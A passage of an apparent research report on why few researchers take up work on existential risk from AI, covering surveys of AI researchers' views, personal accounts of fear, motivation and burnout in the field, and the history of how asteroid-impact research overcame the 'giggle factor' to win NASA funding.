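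The low figure also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Even if every answer in these categories was really about existential risk, it would be the main worry of at most 12% of respondents.

Disbelief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work, explains only part of this. About half of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and about a quarter disagreed. Only 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Convincing a researcher that AGI is coming may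 therefore make them more eager to build it.

Researchers have probably become more worried since 2024. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 AI experts assessed 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. Examples of a catastrophe included a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, both far short of extinction. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported on a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. However, researchers can favour a slowdown without changing jobs, so widespread concern could coexist with a small safety field.

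### What the doubters say

In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, explaining the standard arguments for existential risk from AI and asking what they thought. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used 42 of these interviews to write nine statements about AI and asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with each. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows seven of the statements. The last three columns give average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

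| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
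| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

At least 20% of respondents must have agreed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. These people may think the risk is real but smaller than its loudest advocates claim, or they may have had lesser catastrophes in mind. Few respondents were hostile to safety work, so hostility cannot explain why most of them work on something else.

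Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that its users can control, while people in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. The first group was more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that we can switch off a dangerous system. A person who thinks of AI as a tool has little reason to work on keeping it from seizing power, though they may worry a lot about who uses it. One respondent wrote that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

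Some of the disagreement is about timing, but believing that AGI is more than a few years away does not necessarily keep people out of the field. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report on a survey of about 125 researchers already working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. These researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years either.

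### Whether unfamiliarity explains the doubt

Many of Field's respondents knew little about AI safety research. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. About 63% had at most heard of the term. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think the risks are overstated, and Field suggests unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism.

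The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing the term and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some of the correlation probably comes from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were worried. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. A researcher can also understand that a system might resist being switched off without knowing the AI safety term for this. About half of the respondents thought that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

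Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds by having each participant read one of four texts and then rate the statements again. Three of the texts warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that any of the texts had caused the increase. The result suggests that just handing out introductory essays will achieve little, but it doesn't rule out the unfamiliarity theory, because a few pages may be too little to change a career researcher's mind.

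Some readers objected to the kind of argument they were given. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another said that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to extrapolate from past trends. These people had read and rejected at least one argument for existential risk, so their refusal was at least partly reasoned, whether or not they were right.

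### An insider's explanation of inaction

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to explain why many researchers gave substantial probabilities to disaster but carried on with their usual work. He thought most of the field assumed that things would go well by default and that nothing needed to change until the evidence was overwhelming, even though they had no confident argument that AI would be safe. He offered four differences in mindset as a partial explanation.

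Bensinger thought that AI researchers were cautious about making dramatic predictions but not about preparing for dramatic outcomes. An engineer planning a toll bridge needs both kinds of caution, and should assume light traffic when estimating revenue but heavy traffic when deciding how strong to make the bridge.

He also thought the bystander effect kept researchers waiting for a clear signal that it was acceptable to worry. The other two differences are that researchers treat AGI as just another machine learning system and that extinction seems psychologically distant to them.

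Surveys support parts of this account. Grace's respondents often expressed moderate worry rather than confident dismissal, and many of Field's respondents knew little about the arguments. Field's respondents who saw AI as a tool may also be judging future systems by familiar ones. But 42% of Field's respondents said that AGI was too far away to worry about, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. These beliefs would justify inaction if they were true, so Bensinger probably underestimated how much of the field simply disagreed with him. No survey described here tested whether researchers were copying one another's calm or thinking about extinction in an unusually detached way.

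A commenter on Bensinger's essay questioned whether the probabilities meant much. A researcher who distrusts abstract arguments may write "10%" because a survey requires a number, but never consider extinction when making plans. If so, their inaction is consistent with their actual beliefs. Requiring empirical evidence before changing careers is also defensible, although it could lead people to act too late if the evidence arrives only shortly before the danger.

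The claim that researchers were waiting for permission to voice concern is easier to check now. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. His reason suggests that people had been unsure what their colleagues thought. But AI had also advanced a great deal, so some signatories may have changed their minds about the danger rather than become more willing to discuss it.

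### Reasons other than disbelief

Someone who accepts that the danger is serious may still doubt that their work would reduce it. None of Field's nine statements was directly about this doubt. Most of Grace's respondents considered alignment important and harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigned most of the responsibility for reducing AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other governing bodies. A university researcher who agrees with them could reasonably want more safety research and still leave it to people with more influence.

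The surveys contain very little about how moving into existential risk work might harm someone's career. *Studying People to Study AI* covered fears about careers and publication, as well as lack of funding, time, and collaborators or advisers. But its respondents were already in AI safety and ethics, and the questions were about what kept them from running studies with human participants.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI. In Field's survey, industry respondents were also the most likely to call the risks overstated, though there were fewer than 20 of them. Motivated reasoning could explain this pattern, but people who think AI is safe may also be more willing to take jobs building it. Even so, some employees of AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger by signing *Pacing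 the Frontier*.

A lack of openings, by contrast, affects people who already want to do the work. In interviews about hiring, managers and founders in AI safety said the field was growing fast but had become extremely selective, with many talented junior researchers trying to enter. One view in the published discussion of a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders is that the field most needs experienced people who can start and run organisations, and that most training fellowships act as internships for AI companies. If this is right, telling more students about the danger would mainly add applicants for junior posts.

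The community itself also puts some people off. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked people in AI safety about the movement's mistakes. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical arguments, being too insular, and driving people away by pushing weird or extreme views. The interviewees were part of the movement, so hostility to it cannot explain their criticisms. But they were guessing at outsiders' reactions, and the interviewer had chosen them partly because they were senior and easy to reach.

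Open Philanthropy's survey has more direct evidence. Respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for organisations, writings and groups associated with the rationalist community, a network of people interested in improving their own reasoning that grew up partly around LessWrong. They said some of these had still done more good than harm. The same forum or book can recruit some people and repel others, and a survey of people who stayed will mostly reach those it recruited.

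### The people the surveys miss

Rose acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's survey was mainly about "success stories". It could include people whom the community had partly put off, but not those who had given up on it altogether. If a hundred students attend a meeting and five join the field, a survey of those five may show that the meeting was valuable, but not that it put off thirty others.

Surveys of newcomers have a similar problem. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* used data from AI Safety Support and AGI Safety Fundamentals, two organisations that helped people enter the field, to look for obstacles to becoming an AI safety researcher. The organisations' users could describe the difficulty of getting a job or a mentor, but they had already overcome any embarrassment or disbelief that might have stopped them from looking for help.

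Surveys of AI researchers reach more people outside the community, but most of those invited do not respond. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) pointed out that only 15% had taken part and that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues reported a response rate of 7.6%, but this includes people who did not finish. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of those emailed. Field's response rate was about 10%, and most of the safety researchers in that sample came from the fellowship that funded the study.

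People can also be wrong about their own motives. Someone who joined because their friends had joined may remember the book those friends recommended. Beliefs may also change after a career choice. In the February 2026 survey, the median AI safety leader gave a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, several times the typical estimate in Grace's survey. Some of these leaders presumably joined because they thought the risk was high, but years among worried colleagues may also have raised their estimates.

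These surveys don't show how many people tried existential risk work and left. The 2024 effective altruism survey had about 40% fewer respondents than the 2022 one, but some of the missing people may have left the movement and others may have just ignored the questionnaire. Organisations that keep lists of past applicants, fellows and employees could survey them, including those who turned down an offer, and compare the reasons people give for leaving or declining with the reasons others give for staying.

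## First-hand accounts of fear, motivation and strain

Some people have described how their feelings about existential risks changed over time, which is hard to learn from surveys that count people's reasons. They report that fear or discomfort sometimes kept them from thinking about a danger, and that fear sometimes drove them to work on it until they were exhausted.

### A researcher who looked the other way

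Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, gave his own account of how he felt about his work in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). A BBC headline in May 2023 had reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work, though he had never said so. Years earlier, he had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of advanced AI. He understood its argument "intellectually" but still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

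Bengio thinks he was protecting his self-image. Most researchers want to believe that they are good people doing useful work, and this belief motivates them to continue. The thought that their work might be very destructive hurts, so they brush it aside or look for reassuring arguments. Yudkowsky had suggested that the horror of extinction could bias people in this way, but for Bengio the painful thought was about his own part in it.

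His essay also gives reasons unrelated to pain. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also thought future systems would probably work differently, which made it hard to design safety measures for them in advance. He was glad that other people studied AI safety. Someone could hold all these opinions without avoiding anything, and many of the experts in Field's survey also thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

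When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. After GPT-4 came out, he became 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He signed an open letter calling for more caution, read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he attributed his change of mind mainly to his feelings. He said he had known some of the arguments but did not take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not "have a life in 10, 20 years". He said that "love, not fear" made him dedicate the rest of his life to reducing the risks. The essay also mentions the grandchild, but only after a long account of the technical evidence. The influence of the evidence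 is hard to separate from that of his feelings, because he had little reason to fear for a small child while he believed that human-level AI was many decades away.

He was also unusually able to act, because a leading AI researcher who becomes alarmed can start designing safer systems. The theory of threat and efficacy predicts that people find a danger easier to face when they can do something about it.

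Bengio described his avoidance only after it had ended. Researchers who are still avoiding the subject can't write such an essay, because they would first have to notice that they were avoiding it, and those who studied the danger and dismissed it have no avoidance to describe. His account is good evidence that concern for self-image can delay a leading researcher in taking the danger seriously, but it can't show how many people who share his old opinions hold them for that reason. He asked people on both sides of the debate, including himself, to look for biases in their own thinking.

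### Convinced but not moved

Other people accept the arguments but feel very little. In *In favour of exploring nagging doubts about x-risk*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) described a conversation with a respected professional in the field. Unlike work on poverty or animals, existential risk work did not motivate this person "at a gut level", and they felt a gap between the arguments they believed and what seemed important to them.

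Theories of psychological distance would predict such a gap, but they would also predict that this person would choose to work on poverty or animals. This one case shows that people can work on existential risk without being moved by it, but not how many others felt the same gap and chose other causes.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that protecting humanity from existential risk should be one of the top priorities of our time, but he encouraged the professional and others in this position to try to name their fears and to talk or write about them, rather than ignore their doubts. He thought that people who use arguments to override their gut feelings are probably bad at judging which everyday tasks matter most. Writing about the doubts would also help others, because sound doubts should be put into words and readers who share mistaken ones can see why they are wrong.

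He suspected that people forget this more easily with existential risk than with other subjects. Nobody has experienced an existential catastrophe, so people first learn of the idea through explicit arguments. A community that takes such arguments seriously can discourage its members from taking anything else seriously. If he is right, some apparent barriers are objections that people have not yet put into words. A student who finds the case for AI safety oddly unconvincing might have noticed a flaw in it or might just find extinction hard to imagine, and may not know which.

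Someone who works on existential risk full time replied that analysis could never settle such doubts. They had spent serious time on statistics, logic and philosophy, but would still guess that their own view of the risks was "importantly wrong". They agreed that people should examine their doubts, but warned that some do this for so long that they get nothing done.

In *Why I find longtermism hard, and what keeps me motivated*, Michelle Hutchinson wrote that she felt strongly drawn to other causes and found it hard to turn away from people who are suffering now for something as abstract as the long-run future. Many people she had worked with struggled with this too.

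Some people find the risk motivating rather than distressing. *I don't feel emotionally motivated to work on AI safety* is a reply to people who say those words, written by an employee of the AI safety organisation Nonlinear. The employee was always surprised to hear them, having wanted to save the world since childhood and finding the scale of the problem inspiring. In *cultivating valiance*, another writer says they expected to feel bad about a high probability of everyone dying, but instead "felt energized and empowered". They hoped to pass the feeling on to people whom the risk made anxious or depressed, but did not know where it came from.

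### Excitement and fear as motives

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviews guests for the 80,000 Hours podcast, felt a "high" when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She felt she had learned something important that few people took seriously, and that she had a chance to help. Therapists who treat people in the field told her this reaction was fairly common. Her guest Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, said that people are drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world whether or not it is true. Such beliefs can give them a purpose and a community.

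According to the therapists, the excitement can later turn into a constant low-level sense of emergency, in which people check the news compulsively and feel unable to stop working. Rodriguez said that much of her own motivation came from fear, but the fears she named were of disappointing people and being judged by them. She also admitted wanting to be admired for working hard. Some of the pressure on her came from colleagues and could exist in any demanding job, though an outsider might attribute it to the thought of extinction.

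A LessWrong writer who goes by Valentine described a stronger dependence on fear. In 2012, after about a decade of trying to save the world, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills. In 2020, two years after leaving, he realised that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". Someone who relies on fear this way may find it hard to consider evidence that the danger is smaller than they thought.

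### A survey of strain

Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes that effective altruists favour. He discussed the results with 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Few appeared to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression, but most found the work psychologically difficult. The median respondent selected six difficulties from a list. The table shows the most common ones.

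| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |

About 52% said that these difficulties did at least moderate harm to their productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

Fear of catastrophe does not clearly explain any of the top four. Respondents seem to have struggled at least as much with the feeling that they were not doing enough. One explained that because the world's needs are effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Another alternated between frantic work and burnout. Organisations might therefore keep more of these people by setting reasonable hours than by helping them think about death.

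According to Rodriguez's summary, some respondents said their anxiety fell once they began concrete work, because acting was easier to bear than passive dread. If this is common, giving frightened newcomers a small, useful task early on would help them, though people whose anxiety grew when they started work may already have left.

Therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for a worry, but Greenberg thought this unhelpful for people who have already done so and concluded that the danger is real. He recommended choosing a few trusted news sources and ignoring the rest. A friend of his flies regularly but is still afraid, because he constantly checks the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful. He therefore comes to believe that flying is safe only if he keeps watch. Greenberg thinks reading every alarming story about AI keeps people anxious in a similar way. He also suggested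 experimenting with other motives, such as enthusiasm, in place of guilt. His advice draws on a self-help book he was publishing at the time, and the survey did not test it.

The percentages are rough, since even in a random sample, a figure of 45% from 80 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The respondents were probably not typical, because people under strain may be keener to answer questions about it, while the most exhausted may not have the energy. There was no comparison group, such as junior doctors or charity workers, so the results can't show that existential risk work is unusually hard on people. The published figures also combine existential risk work with animal welfare work, where the suffering is already happening.

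The 45% figure is especially easy to misread. It includes people who thought about working fewer hours but kept their jobs, and leaves out those who had already quit or who didn't apply because they expected strain. It also leaves out donors, who can support the work without thinking about extinction every day.

### A proposal to reconsider the alarm

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) questioned whether the AI risk community should rely on fear, which he had given up himself. He proposed that the community pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if early 2028 felt much like mid-2025. He agreed that AI was a real concern, but suspected that the sense of ever-growing danger was partly an illusion. He compared it to a Shepard tone, which seems to rise forever but actually repeats.

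He tentatively suggested that many people in the community carry distress from infancy and express it as a belief that the world is in terrible danger. In his account, when others agree with them, they feel heard but not comforted, so they describe the danger in more desperate terms. He said he was not committed to the details, only to the possibility that doom attracts people for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

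Valentine also objected to the use of fear on practical grounds. For about two decades, he wrote, the community had tried to frighten people into donating, doing research or frightening others. He thought alarm was useful in a burning house, but compared the situation to a house sinking into quicksand over decades, where people who stay alarmed become exhausted long before they can escape. He blamed fear for burnout and for dishonest, ends-justify-the-means behaviour he had seen in the community, and he wanted its members to describe a future worth working towards.

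Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was the wrong date. Most people he knew who expected powerful AI fairly soon thought it most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be little evidence against their view. Valentine said he had not known this. He had also wondered whether *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, used such an early date to scare people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, answered that he had honestly believed the date, and that he now saw a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2028.

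Another commenter compared the trauma theory to Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why people are wrong without first showing that they are. Yudkowsky had also warned against doing this. Valentine answered that he wanted to find signs of whether his theory was right, but he maintained that no argument for doom, however sound, could show whether shared terror was making the danger look worse than it was. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide how dangerous AI is. One reader recalled being told early in the COVID-19 pandemic to stop worrying, and thought the important question in both cases was whether the danger was real.

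Some commenters accepted that feelings distort people's judgement of AI risk but doubted that trauma was the cause. One claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most of the community, yet expected AGI later than most. This commenter thought that people shared short forecasts partly for companionship. Another pointed out that believing in the apocalypse can be a relief, because unpaid bills and dirty dishes no longer seem to matter. If so, the belief would discourage all work, including work on AI risk.

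Valentine's condition will probably not be met, because AI has advanced so much since mid-2025 that early 2028 is unlikely to feel similar. Commenters suggested tests that do not depend on the date. One proposed comparing how much attention a topic gets with how much it matters for reducing the risk. This commenter thought forecasts of when AGI will arrive get more attention than their practical importance justifies, as the theory predicts, but technical research on how AI systems work gets attention despite having little emotional appeal. The commenter guessed that most people in AI safety act mainly on their feelings and that the rest think strategically, but gave no counts.

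Another suggested measuring people's mood with a standard questionnaire, or their heart rate with a smartwatch, to see whether they feel worse after becoming convinced of the risk. Valentine liked the idea and offered to help design the study. Researchers could extend the study to career choices by recruiting people before they hear the arguments and checking a few years later who has joined the field.

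## How research on asteroid impacts stopped being laughed at

Astronomers who warned about asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s faced ridicule, a different problem from the fear and exhaustion that affect people who already take a danger seriously. Governments now pay for their work and few officials joke about it, so their history may help explain how ridicule ends.

### The giggle factor

The science journalist Leon Jaroff told Time that scientists who studied asteroids in the 1970s "were greeted in Congress by giggles". He may have had the decade wrong, since the astronomer Clark Chapman, who helped found the field, wrote in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that virtually nobody outside it knew of the danger until 1989.

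Chapman writes that in 1988 he and another astronomer, David Morrison, submitted a paper on the present danger from impacts to a conference about past extinctions. The organisers at first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion. After an appeal, they let the two men put up a poster but not give a talk. Chapman also writes that when Vice President Dan Quayle expressed concern about impacts in a speech, columnists and humorists made fun of him, though they had already been doing so before the speech.

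By 1994 this reaction was known as the "giggle factor". In a chapter reproduced at length in Cosmic Tusk's blog post *Adults in Charge?*, Robert Park, Lori Garver and Terry Dawson wrote that anyone who wanted governments to spend significant money on evaluating the danger "must overcome" it. Dawson had worked on the subject for a House of Representatives committee. The chapter describes a 1993 hearing at which some members doubted that the threat was real, and even those who accepted it felt no urgency. The Los Angeles Times' November 2000 editorial *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* defined the giggle factor as a tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings and treat them as Chicken Little stories.

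Some of the resistance had other causes. Wesley Huntress, who ran space science at NASA, thought asteroid searches competed with the basic research he favoured. Chapman supported the searches but thought many other hazards deserved more urgent attention. NASA never released the report of its first workshop on impacts, held in 1981, and some people suspected that officials were avoiding controversy over using nuclear weapons against asteroids. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had been too busy to finish it.

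### From the dinosaurs to a plan for telescopes

A few scientists had recognised the danger decades earlier, including the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson in 1941. Interest grew after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had wiped out the dinosaurs. They had found a layer of 65-million-year-old Italian rock rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. By 1991 other researchers had identified the crater in Mexico.

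In 1990 the House committee directed NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect or destroy them. Morrison led the group that worked on finding them. Its 1992 report, the Spaceguard Survey, took its name from a science fiction novel, which risked making the work harder to take seriously. The group proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, the telescopes would find 90% of the asteroids over 1 kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit.

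The group that worked on deflection met at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and its meeting hurt the effort to have asteroid impacts taken seriously. Edward Teller, who had promoted the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, was a prominent participant, and many speakers wanted to adapt the programme's technology to shoot down small asteroids. Astronomers objected that small asteroids burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Some participants also discussed using antimatter. The organisers kept reporters out, and the press then suspected that weapons scientists were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War. Critics also suspected that some astronomers mainly wanted money for telescopes.

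This scepticism was partly reasonable, because a speaker's financial interest is a fair reason to check their claims. Chapman thinks the scepticism and the ridicule both made NASA keep its distance. It printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. In 1992 it invited proposals for about $1.5 million of search funding, but it eventually distributed less than $500,000.

### Turning the danger into an annual death rate

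Morrison and Chapman needed a way to compare an event nobody had experienced with hazards officials already understood. They described their method in *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter of the Spaceguard Survey, and in *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993).

They took the frequency of impacts mainly from craters on the Moon, which record about 3 billion years of collisions in the Earth's neighbourhood. An asteroid about 2 kilometres wide should hit the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years. Its dust would block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, and they assumed that a quarter of humanity would die. A person's chance of dying this way in a given year is therefore

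1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1/2,000,000.

With about 5 billion people alive at the time, this came to an average of 2,500 deaths a year worldwide, including about 125 in the United States. Tornadoes killed about 100 Americans a year, botulism a few, and car accidents 50,000.

The same method showed that the larger asteroids were the ones to look for. In 1908 an object perhaps 60 metres wide exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened a forest. Explosions of this kind happen about once every 300 years and devastate about 5,000 square kilometres, or 1/100,000 of the Earth's surface. (The chapter prints 1/10,000, but its result follows only from 1/100,000.) The yearly risk to each person is therefore 1/300 × 1/100,000 = 1/30,000,000, a fifteenth of the risk from the larger asteroids.

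An object like the one that killed the dinosaurs would kill nearly everyone, but one arrives only about every 100 million years. That averages 50 deaths a year, about 2% of the total from all impacts. Most of the deaths in the calculation that made the risk from asteroids comparable with that from tornadoes therefore came from a disaster that three quarters of humanity would survive. The calculation gave no weight to future generations, so people could find it persuasive without accepting longtermism.

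The result is very rough. According to the chapter, the true frequency of large impacts could be twice as high or a tenth as high, which would put the average anywhere from 250 to 5,000 deaths a year. The definition of a global catastrophe included the death of a quarter of humanity, and nobody knew exactly how large an asteroid would cause one. The average also doesn't describe any actual year, since impacts kill nobody in almost every year.

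Journalists liked the comparisons anyway. Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* told newspaper readers that they were as likely to die in an impact as in a plane crash. Morrison later wrote in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (2005) that average deaths per year are "meaningless to most people", and that the important question is when and where the next impact will happen. Astronomers can answer that question for the asteroids their telescopes find, because they can predict most orbits many decades ahead.

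The death rate is more useful for judging cost. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that Shulman and Thornley took from the Department of Transportation, 125 American deaths a year are worth $875 million. The proposed telescopes would have cost about $10 million a year to run. They could save those lives only if they found an asteroid on a collision course and somebody managed to deflect it, but $875 million is so much more than $10 million that the telescopes could be worth funding even with considerable doubt about both steps.

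### Money and discoveries since 1994

In July 1994 the pieces of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left black spots as large as Earth that people could see through small telescopes at home. Before the last piece had hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find dangerous asteroids. A committee under Shoemaker took about a year to produce one, and estimated that a ten-year search would cost about $60 million. NASA passed the plan to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against starting the search, because money was short. Congress held no hearings on the plan.

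Interest revived in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting Earth in 2028. They withdrew the warning a day later. A House subcommittee nevertheless held a hearing in May, just before the disaster films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out, and members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the danger. That year NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of asteroids over 1 kilometre within ten years, mostly by upgrading old telescopes.

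| Year | NASA spending on searches | Share of near-Earth asteroids found |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | – | less than 10% of those over 1 km |
| 1998 | $1.4 to $1.8 million | – |
| 2000 | about $2 million | – |
| 2004 | about $3 million | nearly 60% of those over 1 km |
| 2010 | – | 90% of those over 1 km |
| 2025 | – | about 45% of those over 140 m |

Landis, Johnson and Fast report in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that NASA reached the goal about two years late. By 2004 astronomers had already found essentially all the asteroids over 5 kilometres wide, roughly the size that might cause human extinction, and none was on course to hit Earth within a century. A large comet could still arrive with little warning, but the search had removed, at very low cost, most of the known extinction risk from impacts.

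In 2005, Congress set a harder target, asking NASA to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. An estimated 45% had been found by April 2025, according to *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general.

In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, injuring more than 1,000 people. At a House hearing afterwards, NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, advised people to "pray" if an asteroid were three weeks away. Newsweek's *Planning Planetary Defense Against Asteroids* (2014) reported that "no one laughed". NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and in September 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit.

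The new arrangements had their first serious use in early 2025, when astronomers found that 2024 YR4, an asteroid 40 to 90 metres wide, might hit the Earth in 2032. The estimated probability rose to 3.1% on February 18 before further observations ruled out a collision. NASA formally notified other agencies and international groups for the first time, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). The article also cites a 2023 poll in which 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, compared with 12% for sending people to the Moon.

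This popularity has brought only limited resources. Planetary defence received less than 1% of NASA's budget in 2024, and in May 2025 NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant, helped by one contractor. NEO Surveyor, a $1.6 billion space telescope, should find most of the remaining 140-metre objects within 10 to 12 years of starting work. Funding problems delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028, although it may now launch earlier, and it was still being built in October (NASA, 2026).

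### What ended the laughter

Politicians seem to have paid attention to asteroid impacts when there was dramatic news, but that did not guarantee they would spend money. Landis and colleagues credit the comet with "significant impetus" for the search programme, but Congress had already asked for studies four years before the comet struck, and NASA turned down Shoemaker's plan a year after the collision. The mistaken warning of 1998 also led to a hearing, although there had been no impact.

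Good estimates weren't enough to stop the laughter either. According to Chapman, scientists' estimates of the number of nearby asteroids and comets had changed little in the decades before 1990, but people still laughed. The death rate may have helped mainly by giving sympathetic officials an argument they could defend. Harry Atkinson, who led a British government task force on asteroids in 2000, made a similar comparison, saying that people would spend a lot to reduce an equal risk of an accident at a nuclear power station.

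The two reports of the early 1990s offer some evidence that it helped to propose a modest task. Both covered the same danger and reached Congress together, but the proposals for weapons drew most of the suspicion, while a version of the telescope search eventually went ahead. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro wrote that assessing the danger was well worth it because it was "so cheap". Sagan was much more worried about deflection, because somebody could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

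The psychologist Paul Slovic found a similar preference when he surveyed 200 students at the University of Oregon. After reading seven pages of news articles about impacts, the students showed modest support for detection but considerable opposition to weapons in space. They also considered the scientists more credible than Slovic and his co-authors had expected. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but journalists and officials may have laughed more than the public did.

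Respected advocates helped in some cases but not in others. Luis Alvarez had a Nobel Prize, Sagan was famous, and astronauts helped found the B612 Foundation in 2002 to promote asteroid deflection. But Quayle was mocked despite his high office, and Teller's reputation made people more suspicious. Dawson, who was little known, may have mattered more. He kept the subject before Congress until 1995, and Chapman cites the departure of people like him as one reason Shoemaker's plan made no progress.

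Officials probably agreed to pay in the end because the search was cheap, had a clear end point, and was backed by a defensible estimate of the risk. That doesn't fully explain why people stopped laughing, because some kept laughing after the funding was approved. In 2003, five years after NASA adopted its goal, an official at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development still called the giggle factor "the biggest barrier we have", as Lyman reported in *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (2003). NASA's administrator was still warning about it in 2019, according to TheBlaze's *NASA chief* (2019). Astronomers found most of the large asteroids while some people were still laughing, and their success may have helped make the subject respectable.

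### How far the case applies to AI and pandemics

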